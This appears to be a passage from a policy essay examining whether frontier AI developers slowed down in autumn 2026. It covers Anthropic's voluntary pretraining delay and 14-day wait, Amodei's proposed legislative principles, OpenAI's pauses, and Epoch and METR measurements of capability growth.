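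OpenAI named an incident as the reason for its September pause, which began eight days after Altman endorsed slower development. It had already paused for a similar reason before the endorsements, and there is no evidence that a rival stopped at the same time or that OpenAI expected one to. Both pauses look like one company dealing with its own accidents. They may still have made coordination easier, because a company that can stop quickly is better able to keep a promise to stop. OpenAI's frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

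### What Anthropic did alone

Anthropic's largest step did not follow an accident. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He wrote that no security incident or credible fear of one had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The announcement was part of Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists the company's voluntary steps:

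- **Delayed pretraining.** Work on the next model moves from November to January at the earliest, so that Anthropic can protect its weights better and improve its alignment.
- **A 14-day wait.** After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for two weeks in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security research can use it immediately.
- **A pause in releases.** Anthropic will not generally release new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improve.
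- **Staff.** Dozens of technical employees have moved from capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and over 100 more are following.
- **Security.** The most sensitive models run on restricted computing clusters, and Anthropic has fixed over 18,000 security issues.

Amodei calls these steps experiments, which leaves Anthropic free to end them. They are also hard to observe from outside the company, because the public can see whether Anthropic has released a model but not when a training run would otherwise have started or which model a researcher is using. An embedded evaluator could check both.

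The effect of the 14-day wait depends on how much better the new model is at research, because staff can keep using the old one. If the new model would make research 20 per cent faster, Anthropic does 14 days' work during the wait instead of 16.8, which sets it back by a little over two days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the setback is seven days. It can never exceed 14. The wait therefore slows Anthropic more as AI gets better at improving itself, but still not by much.

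Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer grossly inadequate. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to a driver near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 50, and now thinks 85 would have been more accurate than 50. If self-improvement would take six more generations of models to reach its dangerous end, as Häggström supposes, the waits would add at most 12 weeks in all. This criticism of the waits is fair, but it leaves out the delay in pretraining, which may set Anthropic back more. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

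Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the day the essay appeared, less than two weeks after the company went public. One morning's trading can't show why they rose, but it gives no sign that shareholders expected the delay to be ruinous. Part of the delay also serves the company directly, because it would lose a very expensive product if its weights were stolen.

Amodei expects other companies to copy Anthropic's precautions even without an agreement, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Competition for staff could therefore spread a precaution without companies having to trust their rivals. This should work best for practices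 that are visible and don't demand much of a company, such as admitting evaluators. It seems less likely to spread a slower pace of development, since a company that falls behind also becomes less attractive to many recruits.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the recruiting story but worries that candidates may cite a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. The larger objection is that a company trying to lead on safety by staying at the frontier also gives its rivals a reason to develop AI faster. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the field and that a company can exert some influence from behind. His case for staying at the front therefore depends on how much more influence the leader has, and he offers his own experience as evidence.

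### Five principles for a law

In the same essay, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. The government or licensed outsiders would test models and could block their release or further training. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. A developer would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. It also could not train or deploy models past certain capability levels without matching gains in safety and security.

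Amodei had already asked in June for mandatory testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, as Axios reported. The compulsory wait, which he suggested should last 60 to 90 days, was new. Parekh believes no other head of a frontier company had proposed one.

The difference between that figure and Anthropic's own 14 days is a rare measure of how much a developer's caution depends on its rivals. Anthropic will wait alone for only a sixth to a quarter as long as it would have everyone wait. Over Häggström's six generations, the compulsory version would add up to about 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. The voluntary version would add up to only 12 weeks. A sincere company would behave this way in an assurance game, though a company that wanted rules to slow its rivals might make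 the same proposal.

Amodei rejected a complete halt as "infeasible and undesirable". He also wanted states to remain free to pass stronger laws and companies to stay liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they complied with the new rules.

### Did the frontier slow down?

The releases that autumn show little sign of coordinated precautions. Meta released its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, the same day as the Paris Call, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

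Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain equals a little over four months' progress at that rate. Epoch AI, which runs the index, reported the score in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) and found that it beat the earlier trend. A week later, Epoch AI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

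METR reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. On 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it reported that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's newer and harder tasks, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours.

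These figures alone do not show that pacing failed. The companies began work on their November models before the September endorsements, so a September decision to delay the next run could not have affected those models. The run that Anthropic postponed will not begin before January, and any effect on released models will come later. METR's doubling time also describes a trend that was under way long before September, and a few slower weeks at the end would hardly change it. At that rate, a company six weeks behind schedule would have models with time horizons about 23 per cent shorter than otherwise, a difference that measurement uncertainty could easily hide.

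Nobody knows, either, how fast the companies would have gone without the calls. OpenAI lost 11 days of training on its most capable models in September and still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Without the lost days, it might have released the model sooner or trained a better one. METR's assessment suggests that Anthropic was already speeding up before September, so it could have slowed down relative to its own plans and still made fast progress.

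The timing of the releases is harder to excuse than the speed of training, because a company can hold back a finished model at any time and these companies chose not to. Anthropic announced its pause in general releases three weeks after putting a record-breaking model on sale. But Amodei's main concern in September was AI that helps build its successor, and a developer can use a model for that without releasing it. Holding back Claude Fable 5.2 would have reduced the risk of misuse but done little to slow Anthropic's own research.

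### Measuring the pace

Companies need a way to measure how fast their models are improving if they are to slow down together. Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) reports that by early December, Anthropic and OpenAI were sharing data on how quickly their models were improving, but disagreed about how to measure that improvement and when to slow down.

METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate that the company's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If Anthropic and another company had agreed to go no faster than 1.5 times their old rates, these methods would have put Anthropic anywhere from well within the limit to almost double it. When METR included models from all developers,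 the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

OpenAI has released data on its models' perplexity over time. Mowshowitz called this an excellent sign, and Amodei gave the company credit for it. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. The measure does not depend on exam questions that models eventually master, but companies can compare their figures only if they use the same text and count it in the same units. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. A limit based on perplexity alone could allow such improvements,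 much as a limit on computing power would have permitted the hypothetical firm's quiet automation. An index of benchmarks would detect them if the benchmarks were hard enough.

Even with a perfect measure, the companies would still have to agree on when to slow down, and their safety policies suggest they may be far apart. METR's central estimate puts a company in Anthropic's position very close to Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress but far below OpenAI's threshold of fivefold progress. The comparison is rough because the two policies use different baselines and measures, but better data would not remove a gap that large.

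OpenAI also looks more to governments. Altman told the United Nations Security Council on 23 September that the company would slow down, and he called for national and international standards. Amodei wants a law too, but he has put numbers on the wait he proposes and has already started a shorter one. Rivals can test a number, and 14 days is an easier starting point for negotiation than a general promise to go slower.

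### Two readings of the autumn

A supporter of the companies can point out that the extinction statement of 2023 committed nobody to anything, and that the promises to the White House that summer required nobody to slow down. In 2026, outsiders were working inside two rival developers within about ten weeks of the September endorsements, and METR had shown that one of them was closer to its own danger threshold than it had told the public. Anthropic then postponed a training run by six weeks without waiting for a law, an accident or a rival to do the same. Its policy did not require the delay, because it promises one only when Anthropic is clearly ahead, and OpenAI had just drawn roughly level. David Sacks had dared the companies to pace themselves without the government, and Anthropic at least began to. A supporter can also argue that Anthropic wanted more than favourable rules, since it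 could have published the same essay without delaying the run.

A critic could still find these measures weak. The companies' leaders had described a danger that might soon be beyond anyone's control, but the only slowdowns that followed were OpenAI's pauses to deal with its own incidents and a six-week delay at Anthropic, which had just released a record-breaking model. OpenAI gave its assessors less access than Altman had promised, and Anthropic can end its experiments at any time. The agreements that the most companies joined were the least demanding, and none limited the pace of development.

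The two readings differ mainly in what they compare the companies' response to. The response that autumn was considerably better than what developers did after earlier warnings, especially in how much outsiders could learn, but it was very small relative to the danger the leaders themselves described. The critic has the better case on speed, because no company is known to have slowed down on the understanding that another would too.

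Anthropic's delay gives its rivals a chance to change that, as the leader's wait does in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy. If OpenAI or Google postpones a training run in response, the six-week delay could start a coordinated slowdown. If they use the time to take the lead, Anthropic will have to decide in January whether to wait again.
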